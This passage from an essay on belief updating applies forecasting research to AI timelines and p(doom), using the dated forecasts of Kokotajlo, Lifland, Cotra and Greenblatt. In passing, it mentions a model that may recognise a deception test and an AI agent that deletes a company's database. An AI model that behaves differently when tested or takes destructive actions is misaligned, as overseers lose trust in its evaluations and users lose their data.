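But you shouldn't ignore everyone after the first. Suppose each of the five also has some independent evidence that should multiply your odds by 1.2. Together, the shared paper and the independent evidence should take you from 10% to about 36%. If you used the same evidence but counted the paper five times, you would reach 90%.

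Correlation neglect can make people too calm as well as too worried, for instance when five friends reassure them after all reading the same essay. Enke and Zimmermann suggest that it may help explain why groups often end up with more extreme views than their members started with. In an AI safety group whose members read the same papers, each can mistake the others' worry for independent confirmation of their own.

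### What carries over to AI

Participants in the card experiment could calculate how strong a card was from the numbers on the screen, and the basketball study used records of past games. Nobody has comparable figures for AI. When a model passes a test for deception, some people are reassured, while others think it may have recognised the test. Augenblick and colleagues' theory assumes that people know which way evidence points, and predicts that they will generally underreact when the direction is unclear to them. So the weekly reader may overreact to a frightening demonstration but underreact to an ambiguous test result.

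Other experiments, none of them about AI, suggest that whether people overreact or underreact to evidence depends on the problem. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2023) found that people overreact to noisy evidence in complicated situations and underreact to precise evidence in simple ones. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2021) found that people underreacted when working out a hidden fact but overreacted when using the same information to forecast an outcome. A p(doom) is a forecast about a complicated subject, so both results suggest that overreaction is the bigger worry.

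Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) found that people who overestimate the accuracy of their beliefs update less, which may describe some of the most confident people on both sides of the AI debate. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) showed that people who neglect several features of a problem at once can overreact to strong evidence as well as weak. We therefore can't apply the 64% changeover from the card experiment to AI news.

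People also have to decide which theory to use when they interpret evidence about AI. In *Model Uncertainty*, Musolff and Zimmermann (2025) had participants estimate a company's value without knowing which of two models determined it. When the models were complex, participants ignored this uncertainty. Someone who thinks a lab result would be alarming under one theory of how AI systems form goals, but meaningless under another, may similarly react as if one theory were certain.

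The news is also a selected sample. An AI agent that deletes a company's database makes headlines, while thousands that finish their work without incident do not. A reader can therefore see a long run of worrying stories even if the systems aren't becoming more dangerous. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) found that some people fully corrected for such selection, but many ignored the information they weren't shown.

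With AI, correlation neglect is easier to correct than misjudging the strength of evidence, because you can do it by finding out where people heard something, without having to judge how strong the evidence is. If five people repeat the same lab result, it still counts as one piece of evidence, whether it should double your odds or barely change them.

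## The dated forecasts of individual AI forecasters

Trend extrapolation is easiest to test on forecasters who publish a date for advanced AI and keep revising it. The date is usually a timeline median, meaning the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a stated level of AI will have arrived by then. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have two of the longest records. Both work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025.

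In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. Some had compared the year he once thought most likely with his new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. To correct them, Lifland set out both men's past medians in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). By AGI (artificial general intelligence) they now mean AI that can match the best human specialists in almost any kind of mental work. This is Kokotajlo's record, with two later entries from the group's updates:

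| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | Gave 30% by 2040 on Metaculus |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | Gave 40% by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Date for a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | Had recently joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and a colleague |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | A conversation about timelines |
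| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | |

The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo gave no median in 2018 or early 2020, so Lifland estimated one from his Metaculus forecasts. The November 2020 figure is for the moment when it becomes too late to prevent a bad outcome, which could come before AGI.

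Lifland's own record starts later, and he gives more of his reasons:

| Date of forecast | Lifland's median for AGI | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Thought AI safety circles favoured early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Had underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who had earlier dates |
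| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from a new forecasting model |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to that model, among other things |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Results from its replacement |
| January 2026 | 2035 | |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | |

### Repeating the last revision

Someone who takes a probability "all the way" ends at 100%, but a date has no such endpoint, unless it is today. We can instead test the more modest rule of assuming the next revision will be the same size as the last one and making it immediately. The table shows the results of applying this rule at several points.

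| When | Forecaster | Last revision | Date the rule advised | Next new median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Kokotajlo | 20 years earlier | 2030 | 2030 |
| November 2020 | Kokotajlo | 20 years earlier | 2010 | 2029 |
| July 2022 | Lifland | 10 years earlier | 2040 | 2038 |
| December 2022 | Kokotajlo | 2 years earlier | 2025 | 2028 |
| January 2024 | Lifland | 12 years earlier | 2026 | 2035 |
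| April 2025 | Lifland | 1 year earlier | 2030 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | 5 months later | mid-2031 | mid-2029 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | 2 years later | 2037 | mid-2033 |

The rule would have helped Lifland a great deal in 2022, bringing his forecast within two years of the one he held 18 months later. For Kokotajlo in November 2020, it would have given an AGI date a decade in the past. Shortening his remaining wait in proportion, from 30 years to ten and then to three, would have avoided that impossible date but given him a median around the end of 2023. In January 2026, the rule would have moved both men's forecasts in the wrong direction. They had spent most of 2025 moving their dates later, but within three months they had moved them about a year and a half earlier.

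The full record up to April 2026 contains 15 revisions that we can compare with the next one, if we treat Lifland's January 2026 figure as a repeat of November's. The next revision went in the same direction 11 times. If each direction were random, at least 11 matches would occur about 6% of the time. But the rule came closer to the next median than leaving the date alone in only seven of the 15 cases. Its typical miss was about two years, compared with a year and a half for no change. Repeating half of the last revision would have worked somewhat better, beating no change nine times and tying once.

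So the two men's revisions tended to continue in the same direction, which is some evidence of sluggishness, but the revisions varied too much in size for the full rule to help. The 15 cases are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Kokotajlo moved to 2028 partly because Lifland had persuaded him, so their revisions weren't independent. And the test only measures how well the rule predicted their next opinions, not how close it brought them to the truth. If AGI arrives in 2040, moving Lifland from 2050 to 2038 faster would have brought him closer to the right date sooner, but then moving him on to 2031 would have taken him further away.

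Lifland's reasons also show why the direction of a run of forecast changes is weak evidence of its cause. In mid-2024 he moved his dates earlier, partly because of the people he was spending time with. Their influence could reflect useful evidence or correlation neglect. A year later he moved his dates later, partly because he had corrected his own model. Extrapolating that second change would have meant assuming that he would keep finding errors that had made his dates too early.

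### An argument about surprises in 2022

Lifland and other forecasters had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When Lifland published his revision in July 2022, a commenter argued that, since the forecasts had all underestimated the pace of progress, people should extrapolate from that pattern and expect human-level AI sooner than they otherwise would.

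Lifland replied that a few results shouldn't change people's views too much. An earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions had found weak evidence that forecasters instead expected more progress than occurred. He thought MATH and MMLU mattered more than the average question in that analysis, but not enough to strongly outweigh its overall evidence.

The commenter turned out to be right about the direction, since Lifland's next recorded median was 12 years earlier. But Lifland had already moved his median from 2060 to 2050, largely because of the same benchmark results. To move it again for that reason without counting the surprise twice, he needed evidence that ten years was too small a response, as well as evidence that his benchmark forecasts had been too low.

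The commenter was extrapolating forecasting errors, which is often better than extrapolating revisions. If you repeatedly predict scores of 50% and the actual scores are 70%, you have a good reason to raise your next prediction. A series of revisions to a predicted AGI date can't be compared with an outcome in this way, because nobody knows the actual date yet.

### The jump in November 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland explained why they had moved their dates earlier again. New models had continued a fast trend in METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a human. Both men cut their estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months to four or four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding, because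 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The model therefore affected his forecast in two ways, and he was double counting unless it had impressed him for reasons that its time horizon didn't capture.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates were only slightly earlier. METR later estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

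They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this as an AI so good that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's members now give AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

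An observation that had a 4% chance can multiply a forecaster's credence by as much as 25, so a sudden jump doesn't prove that the forecaster had been updating too slowly. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that many of November's revisions corrected earlier failures to update. He asks what people had expected METR to report, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. This is a fair complaint about anyone who believed the companies and was still surprised, but someone who had suspected them of exaggerating did learn something when an outside group found a similar acceleration.

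Mowshowitz also worries that some people have gone too far. The economist Karthik Tadepalli makes this case in more detail in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Tadepalli points out that METR studied AI's contribution to AI research, not whether automating that research would quickly produce AI that surpasses experts in everything else. People who expect AGI to take a long time often doubt that it would, because AI may struggle to get data from other fields.

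Suppose METR's report raises someone's estimate of the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 from 20% to 60%. If they think AGI would then have an 80% chance of following before 2028, their estimate for AGI by that date rises from 16% to 48%. If they think it would have only a 10% chance, their estimate rises from 2% to 6%. The estimate triples in both cases, and neither change is necessarily too large or too small. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration, so even the move to 60% may be too large.

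On 27 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. It describes Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence in 2027, the year he gave as his median for AGI until early 2025. In January 2026, an extrapolator would have advised him to move his forecast further from 2027. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median for full automation was 2040.

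### Why a median can drift

A coherent person's credence that AGI will arrive by 2036 is a martingale, but their median date need not be. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts illustrate the difference. Her influential 2020 report estimated when we would have transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022), she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

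Suppose someone holds exactly these views, and 2030 comes without transformative AI, which they had thought 85% likely. If there is no other relevant news, they have to remove the 15% chance that it would already have arrived and rescale the remaining 85%. Their new median is the date by which they had originally given transformative AI a 57.5% chance of arriving (15% plus half of 85%). That is about 2047 if the chance is spread evenly over the 2040s.

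The other possibility doesn't balance it. If the AI arrives before 2030, say in 2026 on average, the median becomes the date it arrived. The average of the two outcomes is

0.15 × 2026 + 0.85 × 2047.5 ≈ 2044

So this person should expect their median to move about four years later, even though they are reasoning perfectly. They shouldn't move it to 2044 now, because 2040 is still the date by which they give a 50% chance. Their probability of transformative AI by 2036 is consistent with conservation of expected evidence, because it rises to 100% if the AI arrives before 2030 and falls to about 23.5% if it doesn't, and the weighted average is still 35%.

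A forecaster's median can also move earlier when everything happens on schedule. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains why in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). His median for AI that contributes more to AI research than all human researchers is early 2031, and his median for AGI is about three and a half years later. But he thinks if AI reaches the research milestone before 2035, AGI will probably follow in about 1.75 years.

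The numbers differ because each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and these possible delays together push the AGI median later. When one step finishes on time, it can no longer cause a long delay. If AI passes the research milestone in early 2031, as Greenblatt expects, he should therefore move his AGI median from mid-2034 to around late 2032. To an onlooker, he would seem to have been updating too slowly, since he became more bullish when AI only met his forecast, but the change follows from ruling out a long delay at that step.

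Medians can also make a change of mind look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2070 to about 2050 when he raised his probability of human-level AI by 2040 from 30% to 40%. The median moved that far because he had spread much of his remaining probability thinly over distant dates. To check whether they are updating predictably, forecasters should record their probability for a fixed year, using the same definition of AGI each time.

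Forecasting an earlier date for AGI does not by itself raise a person's p(doom) for the century. Suppose someone gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives. Their p(doom) from AGI arriving this century is 18%, and it stays at 18% if they move their median arrival date from 2040 to 2030 without changing either figure. Their p(doom) by 2035 would rise, for instance from 8% to 12% if their chance of AGI by then went from 40% to 60%.

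Someone who also thinks an early arrival is more dangerous should raise their p(doom) further. Lifland and colleagues, for example, warn that companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they call for a pause if one is coming in 2027. But we can't work out how big the rise should be from the date alone, and the back-test above doesn't test whether anyone's p(doom) moved predictably.

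### Missing in both directions

Greenblatt's record is more useful here because he has repeatedly given a probability for the same deadline. At the start of 2025, he gave AI about a 25% chance of fully automating AI research by the start of 2029. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered this to about 15%. He had thought AI companies might achieve a very large jump by using far more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, but progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

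Another ten-point fall would have taken Greenblatt's forecast to 5%, but in early 2026 he raised it back to about 26%, or 30% for a slightly weaker milestone. One above-trend model hadn't changed his forecast much, since he expected some variation, but several in a row did. He had also seen AI complete well-specified software projects that would take a person months or years. He had previously guessed that AI could handle tasks of this kind about four times longer than those in METR's tests, and now thought it could handle ones about 20 times longer.

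He ended up almost exactly where he had started, after two revisions of about ten points. He may have overreacted to 2025, to early 2026, or to both, but two revisions are too few to tell. He describes his estimates as unstable, and says that another week of thinking had moved them moderately towards later dates. Such changes may improve a forecast, but they don't come from new evidence about AI.

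The same news can also affect forecasts for different deadlines differently. In 2025 Greenblatt lowered his probability for 2033 by only five points, from 50% to 45%. Fast but steady progress made both an imminent breakthrough and an imminent stall look less likely. Someone who started with lower probabilities for both years might reasonably have raised one or both after seeing the same results.

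Cotra's mistakes in 2026 went in the same direction as her earlier ones. On 14 January, she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks. The longest measured at the time was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20, and she added a few hours because recent progress looked faster. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours.

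A few weeks later, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours at the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

If Cotra's uncertainty about the logarithm of the time horizon followed a bell curve, her January figures implied about a 1% chance of a time horizon over 100 hours. By the 1/x limit, there was then at most about a 2% chance that she would ever consider that outcome at least 50% likely. She did so within a few weeks, so her January range was probably too narrow. She could have widened her next forecast for this reason, but it doesn't follow that she should have doubled or tripled its median.

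She hardly changed her other forecast. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Several forecasters told her this was too high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right again. AI could be much better at software than she had expected and still lack the research judgement that full automation would require.

### From October 2025 to November 2026

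Public opinion about AI agents changed direction even faster than these forecasts. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed agents as "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had spent that period preparing a video on why experts' AGI timelines were getting longer. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) calls the video perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published.

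Wiblin couldn't find any breakthrough that explained the reversal. People had said that agents would need to learn continually on the job or acquire better models of the world, but as far as he could tell, neither problem had been solved. More data and computing power had made the models reliable enough to finish longer tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI results on 40 benchmarks, had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, with no slowdown in late 2025.

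Someone who extrapolated that index in October would have expected much better agents, while someone who extrapolated experts' revisions would have expected AGI timelines to keep getting longer. Only the index trend was evidence about AI. But no one could have used it to predict exactly when agents would become useful, and Cotra's forecast shows that even an adjusted capability trend can be too low.

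Patel changed his mind in one large step, which he says took about three months. He had argued for a year and a half that AI's inability to learn on the job limited its usefulness, and would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027.

Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023, AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Two years later, it won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that these systems still show little ability to ask profound questions or found new fields. But he thinks AI research depends less on those abilities than mathematics does, because companies mainly want methods that work and can test many of them by experiment.

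This resembles tailcalled's case of a low estimate that rests on one obstacle, except that Patel thinks the obstacle still exists but matters less. Still, he had watched AI improve at mathematics for three years. In 2025, he could have written down what he would forecast if AI began solving famous open problems without learning on the job. He might then have made some of his November revision earlier.

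In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that a model like GPT-6 cannot automate all white-collar work. He has kept much of his old argument but changed the date he draws from it.

People with striking revisions to their forecasts are the most likely to publish them. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström described himself as "shortening my timelines again". In October 2026, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone, himself included, had expected too little progress. Revisions towards earlier dates had therefore recently been common as well as newsworthy. The AI Futures Project now publishes regular updates even when little has changed, which makes its recent record less selective.

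## Whether revisions predict further revisions in large forecast records

Forecasting sites, tournaments and economic surveys have collected hundreds of thousands of revisions, mostly on questions that now have answers. These records can be used to test whether people usually update too slowly, which the records of a few well-known AI forecasters can't show. If forecasters update too slowly, a rise today reflects only part of the evidence, so another rise should tend to follow. If they overreact, a fall should tend to follow as they correct themselves. If they update correctly, today's revision doesn't help predict tomorrow's.

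A single run of revisions can also mislead. A sound forecast can drift one way for a long time because a rare jump the other way hasn't happened, as p(doom) does for the person waiting for an alignment solution. A large record covers many questions and includes the jumps, which balance the drifts, so one day's revision of a sound forecast doesn't predict the next.

### Day-to-day momentum on Metaculus

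The forum post *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* responded to Scott Alexander, who had noticed that a Metaculus forecast about a wartime occupation was falling almost every day. He suspected this was partly because the site pools forecasts in a way that keeps old predictions while new ones arrive gradually. To find out whether such drifts were typical, the post took about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and compared each day's change in the community prediction, the median of users' forecasts, with the previous day's change.

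The forecast tended to fall after a rise, which is the opposite of momentum. This probably reflects noise more than overreaction. Suppose the users following a question with few forecasters think the probability is 40%, but one eccentric forecast pushes the published figure up to 43%. The next few forecasts bring it back down, so the record shows a rise and then a fall even though nobody has changed their mind. If noise is the explanation, the reversals should be weaker on popular questions, where one person can hardly move the median. They were weaker, and on the most popular questions the correlation between one day's change and the next was slightly positive, about 0.1.

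In the partial-adjustment model, a correlation of 0.1 means the forecast closes 90% of the remaining gap each day. After a 10-point rise, the forecast should rise only about 1 more point. Even this momentum disappeared over two days, and the analyst had to "torture the data" to find it.

So a Metaculus user would gain almost nothing by extrapolating yesterday's change. But people who complain that forecasters update slowly about AI usually mean over months or years, and a comparison of consecutive days could easily miss that. The post also doesn't report results for AI questions separately.

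### Movement and the uncertainty it removes

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that doesn't depend on how often people revise. It rests on the rule that the sum of a coherent person's squared changes in credence (their "movement") should on average equal the fall in their uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), where p is their credence. Augenblick and colleagues later applied the same rule to market prices.

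To see why, take a single revision from p to q. The movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The person knows 2p − 1 before the evidence arrives, and p − q averages zero because a coherent credence is a martingale. The expression therefore averages zero, and so does its sum over any number of revisions. No uncertainty remains once a question is answered, so the expected total movement over the question's life equals the starting value of p(1 − p).

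Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. A person's credence that both will land heads starts at 25%, so the expected movement is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first toss is heads, their credence rises to 50%, then goes to 100% or 0% after the second. If the first toss is tails, it falls to 0%. We can add two people who update incorrectly after the first toss. A sluggish person moves only halfway, to 37.5% after heads or 12.5% after tails. An overreactor goes to 75% after heads and, correctly, to 0% after tails.

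| Tosses | Coherent person's movement | Sluggish person's movement | Overreactor's movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Heads, tails | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Tails, heads | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Tails, tails | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

On average, the sluggish person moves too little and the overreactor moves too much. But when both tosses are heads, the sluggish person moves the most, because their forecast is still furthest from the answer when it arrives. A single sequence therefore isn't enough to tell which person is sluggish and which one overreacts.

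Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to nearly 600,000 forecasts about world events that 3,408 volunteers made between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, given how much uncertainty the revisions removed. Rounding and careless answers also add movement, but these random errors would have to shift a typical forecast near 50% by about 13 points to explain the whole excess, which Augenblick and Rabin found implausible. Excess movement was also stable among people who forecast often, with a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of the year.

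The economists Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, later applied the test to a US survey about the wages people expected to be offered. They found far more excess movement than the volunteers had shown.

| Record | Movement as a share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events | 120% |
| FanGraphs, an algorithm that gives live odds for baseball games | 93% |
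| Betfair, a betting exchange, during live sport | 105% |
| Survey of expected wages | 518% |

On Betfair, the excess fell to about 1% when Augenblick and Rabin left out the smallest bets. They suggest that markets may dampen individual traders' overreaction. The wage figure is harder to interpret because people surveyed about their pay have less practice and less reason to be careful than volunteer forecasters. However, Brown and Chan's simulations indicate that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the figure.

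The movement test is also better at detecting these faults than the correlation test used on Metaculus. In simulated samples of 100 forecast histories from mildly sluggish people, it detected the sluggishness 63% of the time, compared with 14% for the correlation test. The figures for mild overreaction were almost the same. A weak correlation on Metaculus therefore doesn't rule out some sluggishness or overreaction.

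People who test their own p(doom) with this method will detect wild swings more easily than slow drifts. A coherent person who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement (the sum of squared changes) above 2.69, which is about 270 swings of 10 points. Augenblick and Rabin think the true limit is closer to half that. But they also show that no single history of very small movements can prove a person incoherent, however one-sided it is.

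The formula also gives a surprising result for a p(doom) that climbs from 5% to 20% in steps of 1 point. The fifteen steps add up to a movement of only 0.0015, but the person's uncertainty, p(1 − p), has risen from about 0.05 to 0.16. Any movement at all exceeds the fall in uncertainty when uncertainty has risen, so the test counts this as too much movement, although onlookers would probably accuse the person of moving too little. In effect, the test detects credences that drift back towards 50%. If many people's low credences did this, it would suggest that they had been too confident to begin with, but it wouldn't show that they were slow to respond to each new piece of evidence.

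### Small steps in a forecasting tournament

Small revisions were a sign of skill among volunteers in a forecasting tournament, although people who tell others to "update all the way" often complain that others' revisions are too small. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who answered questions such as whether a president would lose office by a certain date. Augenblick and Rabin's volunteers came from the same tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015, so the two studies aren't independent.

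The average forecaster revised once per question, by about 20 percentage points. Atanasov and colleagues grouped forecasters by how often and how far they revised on some questions, then scored them on the others. The Brier scores below range from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2, and always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| Revisions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
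| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

Small revisions and frequent revisions helped for different reasons. People who made small revisions had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who revised often started no better than anyone else, but improved as the deadline approached. They also followed more links to news stories. People who often re-entered the same number did slightly worse, so returning to a question wasn't enough by itself.

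Forecasters would not necessarily do better by deliberately making smaller revisions. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the scores up to 4% worse, while revisions 20 to 30% larger improved them by only 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have gained from larger revisions and 25% from smaller ones. By this measure, the forecasters revised slightly too little.

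Yet when Atanasov and colleagues used the movement test, they found too much movement on average, mostly among people who made large revisions. Both results can be right, because the simulation scored only the last forecast, while movement includes every revision along the way. Suppose someone goes from 50% to 80%, back to 45% and then up to 75%, and the event happens. Their forecasts moved too much, but the last one was still too low. Advice to make bigger revisions might have improved their last forecast while making the earlier ones worse.

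Half of the tournament's questions lasted less than 81 days, and forecasters could see how accurate they had been. The best forecasters revised in small steps because their first estimates were good. Someone who revises their p(doom) one percentage point at a time also takes small steps, but nobody can yet check whether their first estimate was good.

### Averages that lag while their members overshoot

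Economists have much longer records, because governments publish figures for inflation and growth every few months. Nordhaus called a forecast efficient if it already uses all the information in past forecasts. Earlier revisions to an efficient forecast should not predict its next revision or its eventual error. Most of the forecasts he tested failed this standard.

Revisions may predict further revisions partly because forecasters dislike making large, sudden changes that would look inconsistent. An earlier paper, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984), examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and found that news entered the forecasts slowly, which is consistent with this explanation. It also found possible signs that forecasters followed one another towards a consensus.

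Coibion and Gorodnichenko compared revisions with eventual forecast errors instead of with later revisions. If forecasters raise their inflation forecast from 2% to 3% and inflation then tends to come in above 3%, they raised it too little. By this test, average forecasts in the United States and other countries usually moved too little in response to news.

*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applied the same test to individual forecasters. It used 22 sets of forecasts, on subjects from housing to interest rates, from two American surveys that each had about 40 forecasters at a time. The average forecasts again mostly underreacted, but individual forecasters mostly overreacted. When a forecaster raised a forecast, the outcome tended to fall short of it.

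This is possible because forecasters see different information. Suppose inflation is about to rise by 2 points, and each of five forecasters has a different noisy report of the change. Given the noise, each should move their forecast only 40% of the way to what their own report suggests, but all five overreact and move 60%.

| Forecaster | Change the report suggests | Revision the report warrants | Revision made |
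|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | +2 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| D | +4 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| E | +6 | +2.4 | +3.6 |
| Average | +2 | +0.8 | +1.2 |

The errors in the five reports cancel out, so their average is correct, but the average forecast rose by only 1.2 points, which is 0.8 short. Everyone who revised moved further than their own report justified, but the average still moved too little because nobody used the other four reports. If all five had reasoned perfectly from their own reports, the average would have risen even less, by 0.8 points.

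As the reports circulate, the average will rise towards 2. If E concludes from that trend that forecasters update too slowly and raises their own forecast again, E's error will grow, because E's forecast is already 1.6 points too high. A, who lowered their forecast, should raise it by 3.2 points. The group's trend contains information about inflation that each member lacks, but it doesn't show whether a particular member's last revision was too small. E would have to compare forecasts and reports with the others to find that out.

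Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters react about 50% more strongly to news than they should, although individuals underreacted when forecasting short-term interest rates. Fuhrer, by contrast, finds that individuals significantly underreact in one of the same American surveys, a European survey of professionals and a survey of US consumers. In the card experiments by Augenblick and colleagues, the direction of the error depended on how strong the evidence was, and something similar may be true in these surveys. The lag in group averages is better established than any general tendency of individuals to overreact or underreact.

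### Group forecasts of AI

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress over the coming year in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened. The first five questions were about the best score on a benchmark, and the starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3, which appeared as the survey was starting.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
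|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
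| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. They expected too much progress on SWE-Bench Verified, perhaps because some assumed scores would keep rising quickly until they reached the benchmark's ceiling. They expected too little progress on Cybench, and Epoch AI suggests that some had failed to extrapolate earlier scores, while others thought companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous.

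The largest miss was on revenue, partly because the starting figure was outdated. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so better data would have removed only about a fifth of the error. The rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold.

These forecasters weren't typical of the public. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The group underestimated revenue, which is more striking because people with these views might be expected to overestimate progress. Those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the year about as well as those who expected them later, so accuracy over one year was little help in choosing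 between their longer-term views.

"Always faster than expected" was therefore false in 2025, when software scores and public concern about technology both fell short of the forecasts. The saying fits 2026 better. Cotra's forecast of time horizons and the AI Futures Project's forecast of how much AI would speed up research both proved far too low within months, and Todd's review found that almost everyone had expected too little. AI Digest's survey for 2026 can't be fully scored until the year is over.

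Forecasts can err in the same direction for a long time, but the pattern may not continue. In the surveys that Bordalo and colleagues used, which run to 2016, average forecasts of interest rates were too high for decades, probably because rates kept falling and forecasters only partly adjusted. Lowering those forecasts would have made them more accurate for most of that period. Anyone still lowering forecasts in 2022 would have done badly, because central banks raised rates sharply that year.

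AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by around 2060 in the first two surveys and by 2047 in the third. In 2022, there was therefore almost no trend to extrapolate. After the 2023 survey, another revision of the same size would have moved the date to 2034.

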